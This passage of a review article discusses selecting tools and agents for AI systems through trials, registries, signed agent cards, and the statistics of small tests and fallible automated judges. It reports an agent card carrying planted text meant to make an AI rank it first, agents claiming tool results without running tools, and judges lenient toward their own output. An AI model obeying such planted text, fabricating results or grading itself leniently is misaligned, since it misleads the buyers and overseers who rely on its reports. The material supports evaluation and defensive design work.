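| GAIA | 47% | 19% | 19% | 25% | 41% | 47% |
| SimpleQA | 80% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 88% | 92% |
| MedQA | 92% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Travel team | 7% | 23% | 16% | 23% | 17% | 40% |
| Mortgage team | 7% | 37% | 67% | 40% | 70% | 87% |

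With $30 to spend on tools, trials beat the offline knapsack by only 6 percentage points on GAIA, 4 on SimpleQA and 2 on MedQA. Yuan and colleagues do not give the number of questions, but all their GAIA scores for Claude models fit a test of 32 questions, and all the SimpleQA scores fit one of 50. If so, the lead on each of those two benchmarks was two questions. MedQA left little room for improvement, since the model scored 87% with the single tool that plain retrieval chose.

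The savings are more convincing. The agent whose tools were chosen with trials matched or beat the agent that had every tool, and its tools cost $6 to $12 in total instead of $398. Selection without trials used the full $30 budget on both GAIA and SimpleQA. It selected ten tools for each, many of them irrelevant, such as one for number trivia.

Plain retrieval did badly on SimpleQA mainly because it failed to find a web search tool. A similar mistake on GAIA shows how this happens. The model had listed "Web Browsing" as a skill, and the closest match was `get_article_content`, because both descriptions mentioned web pages. That tool fetches an article but can't search for one, though its description may have been accurate. In these experiments, trials mostly corrected poor matches between skills and tools rather than false claims by providers.

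Yuan and colleagues repeated the tool experiments with six other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4. Over seven models, three benchmarks and two budgets, trials beat the offline knapsack in 30 of 42 comparisons, tied in 9 and lost in 3. The median gain was 4 points. Four gains were above 30 points, three of them on SimpleQA, where the score depends heavily on having a working search tool.

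Yuan and colleagues also gave the trial records to AvaTaR, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions based on its successes and failures. With three tools and a $10 budget, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SimpleQA rose from 24% to 82%. The revised instructions had the agent break each question into parts, choose a tool for each part and change its approach after an error. On MedQA with the same budget, however, the score fell from 91% to 89%.

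### Teams of agents and ten decoys

In the team experiments, a supervisor agent divides the work among specialists. Yuan and colleagues began with about 20 specialists from an existing benchmark and generated others until they had 117, each costing $1. Most of the new ones worked in unrelated fields, such as healthcare or film recommendations. Ten were decoys, which had profiles similar to those of the original specialists but no tools. A travel decoy might offer to book flights but be unable to look one up.

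The decoys are this study's closest example of components whose descriptions overclaim. Methods that selected from descriptions alone often chose them. In the travel test, the offline knapsack picked five agents that lacked the abilities they advertised. The composer consistently avoided the decoys.

The judge's prompt for agents made the decoys easy to catch. The judge marks an agent helpful only if it calls the right tools and uses their output, unhelpful if it says it cannot do the task, and broken if it tries to call a tool it doesn't have, so an agent without tools is bound to fail. The experiment did not include the kind of agent a provider is more likely to offer, such as one that has the right tools but books the wrong flight one time in five. The results are therefore good evidence that trials expose agents that cannot do the work at all, but weak evidence that trials can tell a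 good agent from a mediocre one.

The abstract on the conference's page for *Automated Composition of Agents* highlights the mortgage result, a rise from 37% with plain retrieval to 87% with trials. The offline knapsack had already reached 70% without running any agents, so trials account for at most 17 of the 50 points. Eleven of the twelve published team scores are consistent with a test of 30 scenarios. On a test of that size, 87% and 70% would be 26 and 21 successes, and chance could plausibly produce that gap. The team chosen with trials also had five agents, while the offline knapsack's team had three, so some of the gain may come from the larger team.

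The improvement was clearer in the travel test, where trials raised success from 17% to 40% with the larger budget. Some selection was necessary with either budget. When the supervisor could choose from the whole inventory, it succeeded in 7% of cases because it had trouble delegating among so many agents.

### Where the trials lost

With only $3 for the mortgage team, selection with trials did much worse than selection without them (40% against 67%). The rising threshold is a likely cause. If the weights add up to 24, the thresholds for three successive $1 agents are about 0.4, 1.5 and 6, so the composer can spend $2 of its $3 on the first agents that cover some minor skill. The offline knapsack considers all the candidates together before it buys any.

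The worst result came from Claude 3.5 Haiku on SimpleQA with a $10 budget, where the score was 16% with trials and 58% without them. The composer had bought three tools for $9. By the stated prices, each must have cost $3, so the first purchase left too little for the $8 paid search tool. With Llama 4 Scout and the same budget, the composer bought one $8 tool, presumably paid search, and scored 82% against 16%. The order in which the composer tests tools can evidently matter as much as the tests.

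Repeat runs suggest that the selection itself is unstable. Yuan and colleagues ran SimpleQA three more times in each condition with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two of the four averages were very different from the main results. They concluded that the results were consistent because the three repeat scores within each condition were close together.

| Method and budget | Main result | Average of three further runs |
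|---|---|---|
| No trials, $10 | 24% | 21% |
| Trials, $10 | 24% | 86% |
| No trials, $30 | 88% | 21% |
| Trials, $30 | 92% | 87% |

In each condition, the number of tools and their total price were the same in all three runs, so the researchers most likely selected one set of tools and tested it three times. If so, the small spread shows that an agent with fixed tools scores about the same each time, but not that the composer would choose equally good tools if it started again. A single comparison at one budget is therefore weak evidence of which method is better, although the 92% and 87% with trials at $30 are close.

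The composer's listed purchases and recorded cost don't quite match either. The published list for SimpleQA with a $30 budget has four tools, including paid search, but the recorded cost is $12. At the stated prices, one $8 tool and three others would cost at least $17. The list may come from a different run than the recorded cost.

### Later tests and rival methods

The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with current models. Stronger models should write better test queries and judge the results more accurately. They should also cope better with a long list of tools, which would reduce the benefit of shortening it. They would still be unable to recognise a decoy from its profile if the profile was well written.

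In the largest related study, *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected 9,759 real agents from sources such as OpenAI's GPT Store and Google Cloud Marketplace. They wrote 2,952 concrete tasks and 259 broader descriptions of a goal. For each task, they retrieved 20 promising agents, ran them, and had a language model score the results from 1 to 5. They kept only tasks on which some agents succeeded and others failed. Their results draw on 66,740 runs, so they reflect what the agents did and not just how their providers described them.

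The search methods then had to find the successful agents from their descriptions. ToolRet's retriever did best on concrete tasks, but its first 20 suggestions included only 28% of the successful agents, and only 7% for the broader goals. Agents with similar descriptions often performed differently, and some with dissimilar descriptions performed equally well. Wu, Mammadli and colleagues substantially improved the description-based rankings by adding results from a few probing runs.

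This supports the idea behind the composer but isn't a replication, because the study measures whether a ranking puts capable agents near the top, not whether a team assembled within a budget succeeds. The study's labels also depend partly on descriptions. The researchers could not run every agent on every task, so an agent whose description didn't make its ability clear might never have been run. They also gave less credit to agents that succeeded at something their documentation did not mention, because they considered such successes less reliable.

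Many organisations still choose tools by retrieval alone. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a system at PayPal that combines keyword search with search by meaning. When someone asks for Slack, which the company doesn't use, keyword search finds nothing, but the combined search finds the server for Microsoft Teams. In a test of 49 queries, four had no suitable server in the catalogue. The first suggestion was right for seven of nine queries about infrastructure and reliability. Retrieval like this is fast and works well when the company has already vetted the catalogue. The test measured only how well the system finds tools, so it doesn't show whether those tools work.

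*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) groups the methods for choosing among retrieved skills into four families: choosing afresh at each step of a task, planning a combination of skills, weighing expected benefit against cost, and adjusting rankings after each success or failure. The survey describes weighing benefit against cost, which is the composer's approach, as an emerging criterion and not yet a mature family of methods.

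Learning from past use, which Faghih and colleagues also propose, requires no extra work once an agent is in use, but real users experience the first failures. A sensible arrangement would use retrieval to find candidates, a short trial to remove those that don't work, and records of real use to rank the rest.

### Trials before registration

In the composer, the buyer runs the trial. If a thousand buyers consider the same agent, they repeat much the same work. A registry could instead require one trial before listing the agent, then publish the result for everyone.

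Mittal (2026) makes an economic argument for a similar approach in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*. In a market for lemons, buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so they pay an average price, and sellers of good products have little reason to stay. Descriptions of agents create the same problem. A provider who spends money on reliability publishes the same list of skills as one who doesn't, and neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol through which agents find and call each other, has a field for how often a skill works. The problem gets worse when agents delegate to other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and fail independently, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

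Mittal proposes two kinds of test. A buyer can set a challenge, which is a task whose answer the buyer already knows, or an independent party can test the agent once and sign a statement of the result. False claims become unprofitable when passing the tests and keeping up the pretence costs more than the claim gains. The reasoning is sound, but Mittal took no new measurements, so the size of the cost and the gain in practice is unknown.

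*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) is a detailed design for a registry with a compulsory trial. An agent's creator submits a signed description of its abilities and chooses rules from a shared library for checking them. The agent then performs a sample task inside protected hardware of the kind used in cryptographic attestation. Several verifiers compare the record of the task with the chosen rules. If they agree that the agent passes, the registry stores the proof on a blockchain and lists the agent as verified. The creator must renew the verification at intervals, and each update gets its own version record, so users can see which version passed.

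This would remove agents that do nothing, such as the ten decoys, if the rules require the claimed work. But the creator chooses the rules and can choose easy ones. One example in the design is a check that a service's address responds, which an agent could pass even if it did its job badly. A single sample task is also weak evidence that an agent can handle a whole class of tasks. The hardware's proof covers only the trial, not how the agent behaves afterward. Goenka and colleagues leave performance tests and the study of fake capability claims to future work.

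An assessor who chooses the tests avoids the first of these problems. In *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the maturity of agents, the assessor first rates an agent by reading its code, and can then run that exact release in a separate environment on attack cases the developer has not seen. The assessor can lower the rating if the test results don't support it, or raise it if they show strengths that the code reading missed. These tests provide much stronger evidence than a task the developer chose, but someone has to pay for them and repeat them for later releases.

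### Why a signed profile is not a tested one

Agents that use A2A identify themselves with an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, description, skills and address. The protocol lets the provider sign the card but doesn't require it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains that a valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. A provider can still validly sign a card that contains false claims.

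Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers read them all and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent named Einstein, contained a claim of 94.7% accuracy and the instruction that "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The reviewers judged only the text, so "benign" means that a card contained nothing manipulative, not that the agent could do what its card described. They would have classified a decoy with a modest, well-written profile as benign.

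Identity checks have the same limit, both in the MCP registry and, as *DelegateEval* (2026) notes, on platforms where people commission agents. They are still worth doing because they let a buyer hold someone responsible and connect today's agent with last month's test results, which are of little use if the provider can attach them to a different agent.

A signature becomes evidence of ability when an independent tester signs a test record. Mittal would have the tester publish a transcript that others can reproduce, acting more like a notary than a judge. The agent's profile could then state, for example, that the agent summarises a certain type of clause correctly 91% of the time on a named test of a given size and date, and that the claim expires after thirty days. Anyone who doubted the figure could rerun the test. But a provider can tune an agent to a public test. If the tester keeps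 some queries private, outsiders cannot check that part of the result.

For agent skills, *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) suggests that a marketplace or an independent assessor, rather than the developer, should examine the submitted files and write the profile. The assessor would list the abilities found, the evidence for each and any uncertainty, then sign the profile for that exact version of the skill. Nobody has built this system yet, and *Beyond Maliciousness* warns that a single sandbox run exercises only some of a program's code. A "pass" in such a profile would mean little unless it identified exactly what the assessor tested, as Ristea and Mavroudis argue for models. A buyer would also need the test queries and the number of successes and failures.

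## How far a few test queries and an automated judge can be trusted

Two successes out of two are weak evidence that a tool works. A tool that handles only half of its queries will pass such a trial 25% of the time. If a buyer tries ten tools like that, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

A system that tries candidate tools in turn until one passes will usually buy one, even if every tool on the list is poor.

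### How many queries a trial needs

Suppose a tool has handled $n$ queries without a failure. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate it could still have is the rate $f$ at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After two clean queries, $f$ is 78%. After ten it is 26%, and a tester needs 59 clean queries to bring it below 5%. For larger samples, $f$ is approximately $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

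Running 59 queries on every candidate takes a lot of work, and a tester who insists on a perfect record will also reject good tools. A sequential trial needs fewer queries because it stops as soon as the result is fairly clear. For example, a tester could accept a tool that gets its first five queries right. If the tool fails one of those five, the tester continues, accepting it once it has nine successes or rejecting it at a second failure. The table shows how often a tool would be accepted under three rules, if the tester always recognises a correct answer.

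| Queries the tool handles correctly | Two out of two | Sequential rule | 59 out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 4% | 0% |
| 80% | 64% | 46% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 93% | 5% |
| 99% | 98% | 99.7% | 55% |

The sequential rule takes four to six queries per tool on average. It cuts the chance of accepting at least one of ten tools that work only half the time from 94% to 31%, but it can't reliably judge tools with intermediate success rates. To tell a tool that works 80% of the time from one that works 95% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of accepting the first and at most a 5% chance of rejecting the second, a tester needs about 50 queries and should accept the tool if it gets at least 45 right.

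These figures assume that each query gives independent evidence. Five rewordings of one request don't, because a tool that fails one will probably fail the others. If queries come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how closely the results within a group go together (from 0 to 1), then $n$ queries are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, twenty queries in four groups of five are worth about seven. Writing more varied queries is often a better use of effort than writing more of them.

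Picking the top scorer from a long list adds another error, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. If ten tools each have a 50% chance of getting any query right, and each is tested on five queries, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets four or more right. The buyer should retest the winner on new queries and ignore its first score.

### False passes and false rejections

The arithmetic so far assumes a perfect judge. A real judge makes two kinds of mistake: a false pass, where it accepts a component that lacks the ability tested, and a false rejection, where it rejects a component that has it.

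Suppose 30% of the candidate components are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, it passes 27 good ones and 14 bad ones. About a third of those that pass are therefore bad, even though the judge is right 83% of the time. This happens because most candidates are bad, so even a modest error rate lets many through.

The raw pass rate of 41% also makes the catalogue look better than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that researchers first developed for medical screening tests. If $p$ is the observed pass rate, $q_1$ the share of good components that the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of bad ones that it rejects, the estimated share of good components is

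$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.41 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = 30\%.$$

With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when fewer than two thirds of the candidates are good, and too low when more are. The correction gives the number of good candidates but does not identify them, so it is more useful to a registry describing its catalogue than to a buyer choosing one tool.

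People also have to measure $q_0$ and $q_1$, normally by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts. In this example, a sample of 100 good and 100 bad components would give an estimate of 30% plus or minus about 8 points by Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula, even with unlimited unlabelled trials. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts spent about 10.8 minutes per task reviewing records of agents using tools. At that pace, labelling 200 single-query trials would take about 36 hours.

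An easier way is to add components already known to be good or broken and count the judge's mistakes. But planted faults tend to be too easy to detect, as they were in Shi and colleagues' test set. The judge's error rates must also be the same for the sample and the components under test, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. A judge that evaluates search results accurately may be much less accurate on tax calculations. If $q_0 + q_1$ is close to 1, the judge barely distinguishes good components from bad ones, and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

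Running more test queries doesn't correct a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails one correct answer in ten, a flawless tool has a 0.2% chance of passing 59 queries in a row.

### How accurate judges are on records of tool use

Published figures for how often automated judges agree with people vary widely, partly because researchers give their judges different evidence. The judge used to train *ParaAgent* (2026) had one of the better results. Over 100 records, it agreed with human labels on 81% to 89% of verdicts, depending on the question. But those records were reference examples, and if most of them deserved a pass, a judge that passed everything would also have scored well.

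Vaghasiya and colleagues audited four benchmarks for tool use, some scored by fixed rules and some by language models. The benchmarks' official verdicts differed from those of experts on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%). On one benchmark with a language model judge, they evaluated the same set-up 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. A tool that clears a 70% threshold once may therefore have done so by chance.

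In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested automated judges that had too little information. Gurram gave three language models an agent's answer and a reference text, which usually described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") instead of giving the correct answer. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with the majority of three human annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewording the prompt could change a single judge's kappa by more than 0.3.

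The annotators had the same poor references and were also often wrong. Gurram wrote a program that recomputed what the simulated tools should have returned and compared this with the agent's calls and answer. Its verdicts differed from the annotators' on 18 records. The tools' actual outputs supported the program's verdict in 16 of these and were ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. A judge's high agreement with human annotators is therefore reassuring only if the annotators had the evidence they needed.

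In one experiment, Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first call, such as London to Manchester, and ran the same task with and without the change. Errors rose from 52.4% to 74.5% of runs as measured by the program, but only from 67.2% to 69.7% by the majority verdict of the three judges. A buyer relying on those judges would hardly have noticed a tool that silently looked up the wrong city.

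The judges in that experiment are old models, and they were given less information than the composer's judge, which reads the agent's steps. Newer judges probably read a record more carefully, but no judge can check a temperature against evidence it doesn't have. Even a judge that reads the steps may get an incomplete log, because agent software often shortens old tool outputs to save space. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes an OpenAI kit that can cut outputs longer than 500 characters once they are more than two turns old, so the tester should save the full log for the judge.

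### With and without a reference answer

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges the user's request, the available tools and an agent's proposed calls. A program scored the same calls against a verified sequence. When the judges had no reference answer, they agreed with the program about 90% of the time on average for clearly worded requests. For vaguely worded ones, each judge's average agreement was between 78% and 80%, although the judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. The program is itself imperfect, agreeing with a human reviewer 92.7% of the time, but that doesn't explain why judges of such different strength had such similar agreement rates.

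One likely reason is that the prompt told the judges to give full marks by default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest agents and by 1 point or less for the others. Combining the six judges didn't help on the vague requests (79.5%, compared with 79.8% for the best single judge) because they made the same mistakes. Letting one judge reason before answering made almost no difference.

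Giving the judge a reference answer improved the agreement of two open-weight models but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, mostly because those two marked down valid sequences that differed from the reference. Verma and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the reference, but their control experiment doesn't fit that explanation very well. On one agent's hardest requests, Gemini scored 84.6% with no reference and 78.9% with either the right reference or one taken from another task. If Gemini had been relying too heavily on the reference, it should have done much worse with the wrong one, so some other feature of the longer prompt may be responsible.

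Judges without a reference also tend to give higher scores than judges with one. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), this was true for all three tested models, but their ranking hardly changed. The higher scores are therefore less of a problem for a buyer comparing tools than for one who accepts every tool above a fixed score.

Known answers help most when the judge can use them to check facts such as prices and dates, and when it can accept any method that reaches the right answer. The known answers also need checking. In the benchmark that Gurram examined, the sequence of calls stored as correct contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, often because the program that wrote the tasks had drawn a value such as a product number twice.

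### Judges that mark their own work

A buyer may use one model to write the queries, run the agent and judge the result. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own output even when the criteria are objective, such as whether a text contains a comma or a piece of code passes a test. When an output had failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it anyway if it was their own.

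The most extreme case was GPT-5, which was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed in its own code as in code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so it probably made this mistake very rarely on unrelated models' code. The bias doesn't require a preference for its own code, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when checking. A majority vote among five judges from different companies reduced the bias in the instruction-following tests but didn't remove it.

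There is less evidence from tool use. Gurram found that GPT-4o judged its own records somewhat more leniently, but had only 50 of them. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 rated the order of its own calls too highly but showed no general preference for its own work. In a trial of ordinary tools, such leniency would benefit every tool the agent tried, so it would cause false passes without favouring one tool over another. In a trial of agents, it could also favour those built on the judge's own model. Using a judge from another company takes little extra effort and is worth doing in either case.

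### A judge that noticed the faults and changed nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Reviewers read the conversations in full and compared their findings with those of the company's automated quality gate. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. By the rule of three, a gate that misses all 23 could still have a catch rate as high as 13% for such defects.

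The judge behind the gate recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only three qualities, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts or order confirmation under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

This example comes from one company's system, and it shows more about how people connect a judge to a decision than about how well judges detect errors. The correction formula doesn't work for a gate that passes everything, because $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$ make it divide by zero. The easiest precaution is to run a deliberately broken component through the entire process and confirm that the process rejects it.

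### Letting the judge look for itself

Some judges can run commands, open files or query a database before giving a verdict. They can gather missing evidence themselves, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the gains over ordinary judges are uneven. Claims in the prompt can also sway these judges. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had correctly moved 21 files, but the judge was told that an expert had found the job unsuccessful. The judge confirmed that all 21 files had moved, yet gave the run a score of 45%. Testers should keep the provider's praise and anyone else's verdict out of the judge's prompt.

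Fixed checks of the system's state are more dependable than an automated judge. In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit, a program first checks whether the required file, booking or database record exists. A language model then judges only matters such as tone, and it can't overrule a failed check. The combined verdicts agreed with experts 95.5% of the time, though the team was assessing its own system. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instead gives the judge a list of database changes along with the conversation. Both approaches require access to the system's state, and fixed checks also require a separate check for each task.

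### Tests that do not resemble the work

Even with a perfect judge and a thousand queries, a test can still give the wrong result if the queries are unlike the real work. When the same model writes the queries and judges the responses, gaps in its knowledge affect both. For example, a model whose information is a year out of date may write a query about who holds an office, then reject a search tool for returning the current holder's name instead of last year's. Queries taken from real requests avoid much of this problem, if the buyer has any and can remove private information from them.

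One-step queries overstate how reliable a tool will be in a longer job, because a 95% success rate per call can fall to 60% over ten calls. Longer test tasks are slower and harder to judge. In the ordering study, the gate most often missed defects that a reader could see only by comparing several turns.

Simulated tools are inexpensive and safe, but their descriptions can also differ from what they do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 34 tools in four benchmarks with their descriptions and confirmed defects in seven. One benchmark simulates a hospital's records. When an agent tries to add a record, the tool reports that the request was "accepted and executed successfully" but writes nothing. The benchmark's designers disclosed this shortcut in their paper but not to the agent. The grader treats the message as evidence, so the score shows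 only whether the agent sent the right request.

A faulty simulator can even cause correct behaviour to be marked wrong. In a benchmark for telephone customer service, one tool adds data to a customer's line. Its description says the line must be active, but that check was disabled in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 test sequences in which the line was suspended for a time. The evaluator gave full marks every time the faulty tool added data to the suspended line, and failed every sequence once they repaired the tool. They designed the sequences to expose this fault, so the result doesn't show how often it affects normal scores.

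A more basic drawback for a buyer is that tests on a simulated copy of a tool measure the copy, which may behave differently from the real tool. It is better to run the provider's real component and simulate only its surroundings, for instance with an invented mailbox or a test bank account.

Test conditions can make a working tool fail or a faulty one pass. A tool may fail because the sandbox lacks a password, a software library or enough memory, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists missing dependencies, wrong file paths and resource limits among the common defects in agent benchmarks. A trial should therefore have a third verdict, "could not test", so that a missing password doesn't count against the tool. Rate limits cause false passes, as with the free search tool that the composer chose. A burst of calls at the expected working rate would reveal the limit, but it would use up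 the allowance and might cost money.

The transcript of a trial also leaves out most side effects. Monitoring files and network traffic can reveal them on the tester's own machine, but nobody outside a remote service can see what it stores. A component may also behave differently during a test.

Components that pass alone may fail together. Nobody can test every combination, but developers can run one set of realistic tasks with the final selection, since that is the system people will use.

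### Tests with deliberate faults

Some testers break a tool on purpose to see how an agent copes, which is useful when the component being tested is an agent. The results are easy to misread. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline. An agent asks a tool to change a flight, and the tool reports success but leaves the booking unchanged. The agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed.

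This counts as ignoring the evidence only if the agent had already seen the unchanged booking. He, Dong and colleagues therefore require the contradicting evidence to come from a source at least as authoritative as the false report, concern the same booking at the relevant time, and be unaffected by the planted fault. The evidence must also be enough, with what the agent already knows, to show that the report is false, and the agent must have received it before first using the false information.

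Agents relied on the false success message in 101 of the 141 runs with this fault. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the real booking, and in 27 it saw the booking only afterwards. In the other 17, the agent saw the booking in time and relied on the message anyway. All 101 runs are good evidence that false success messages spread into agents' answers, but only the 17 are evidence that agents disregard what they have seen.

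A buyer may not want an agent that never checks, whatever the reason, but the two failings need different fixes. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to look at the booking again, the number of matched runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A reminder to check therefore helps with the more common failing. Evaluators also have to trace the evidence in each run separately, because the same agent on the same case sometimes looked at the booking before answering and sometimes after.

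Automated judges did little to tell these cases apart. A language model that was given an explanation of the planted fault flagged 83% of the runs in which the agent relied on the fault. But it also flagged 16 of the 20 runs it assessed in which the fault was present but the agent did not rely on it, compared with 5 of 32 runs without any fault. The model seems to have detected mainly that something in the record was wrong. A judge in an ordinary trial could likewise blame a component for a mistake made elsewhere.

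### When a result expires

A trial result is no longer reliable evidence once the component, the calling agent, the kind of task or the setting changes, so it can become outdated even if the component stays the same.

Test results depend on the calling agent, including the software around the model. In Gurram's tests, Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs when it wrote its calls as plain text, and in 93.5% when it used its built-in call format. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5% once the software showed it which arguments each tool accepts. A buyer who upgrades the agent should therefore retest tools that failed as well as those that passed, since the old agent may have caused some of the failures.

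A change of task can be harder to notice than a software update because nobody has to install anything. For example, a weather tool that passed with city names has not been tested with postcodes. If the judge changes, the old and new scores can't be compared unless the new judge also scores some of the old test records.

A small update doesn't always require repeating the full test, since a sequential trial of about six queries should reveal whether the tool has broken badly. That trial can't replace a record of 59 clean queries on the old version, because even ten clean queries on the new one still allow a failure rate of up to 26%. The more confident the tester is that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, the more the old record still counts.

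Real use produces queries that no tester thought of, and it continues after the trial ends. But automatic monitoring misses many failures. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), Bajaj classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning no measurement then in place had flagged them. Incidents that reach courts and regulators are not a typical sample, and one of Bajaj's categories is silent by definition, so the exact share means little. Reviewing a random sample of finished tasks is a useful supplement to monitoring. At 10.8 minutes each, 59 tasks take about 11 hours to review. If none of them shows a failure, the failure rate in that period was probably below 5%.

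### When a fallible trial is worth running

Despite these errors, a short trial can greatly reduce the chance of choosing a bad component. In the earlier example, a buyer who picks a candidate at random gets a bad one 70% of the time. Accepting only candidates that pass a trial lowers this to 34%, even though the judge passes a fifth of the bad ones. Finding a candidate that passes takes about 2.4 trials on average. The trials are worth running if the harm from a bad component would outweigh the effort of about seven trials. This condition is easily met when a trial takes a few model calls and a bad component would produce days of wrong answers.

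A trial is harder to justify when somebody has already vetted the catalogue. If 95% of the candidates are good, the same trial lowers the chance of a bad choice from 5% to about 1%, so it is worth running only if a bad component would waste at least the resources of about 30 trials. A quick check that each tool responds may be enough for such a catalogue.

A trial can also leave a buyer worse off than no trial if the buyer drops other precautions because a component passed. A component that can delete files or spend money needs tight permissions and a confirmation step even if it passes, because its first serious failure may be irreversible.
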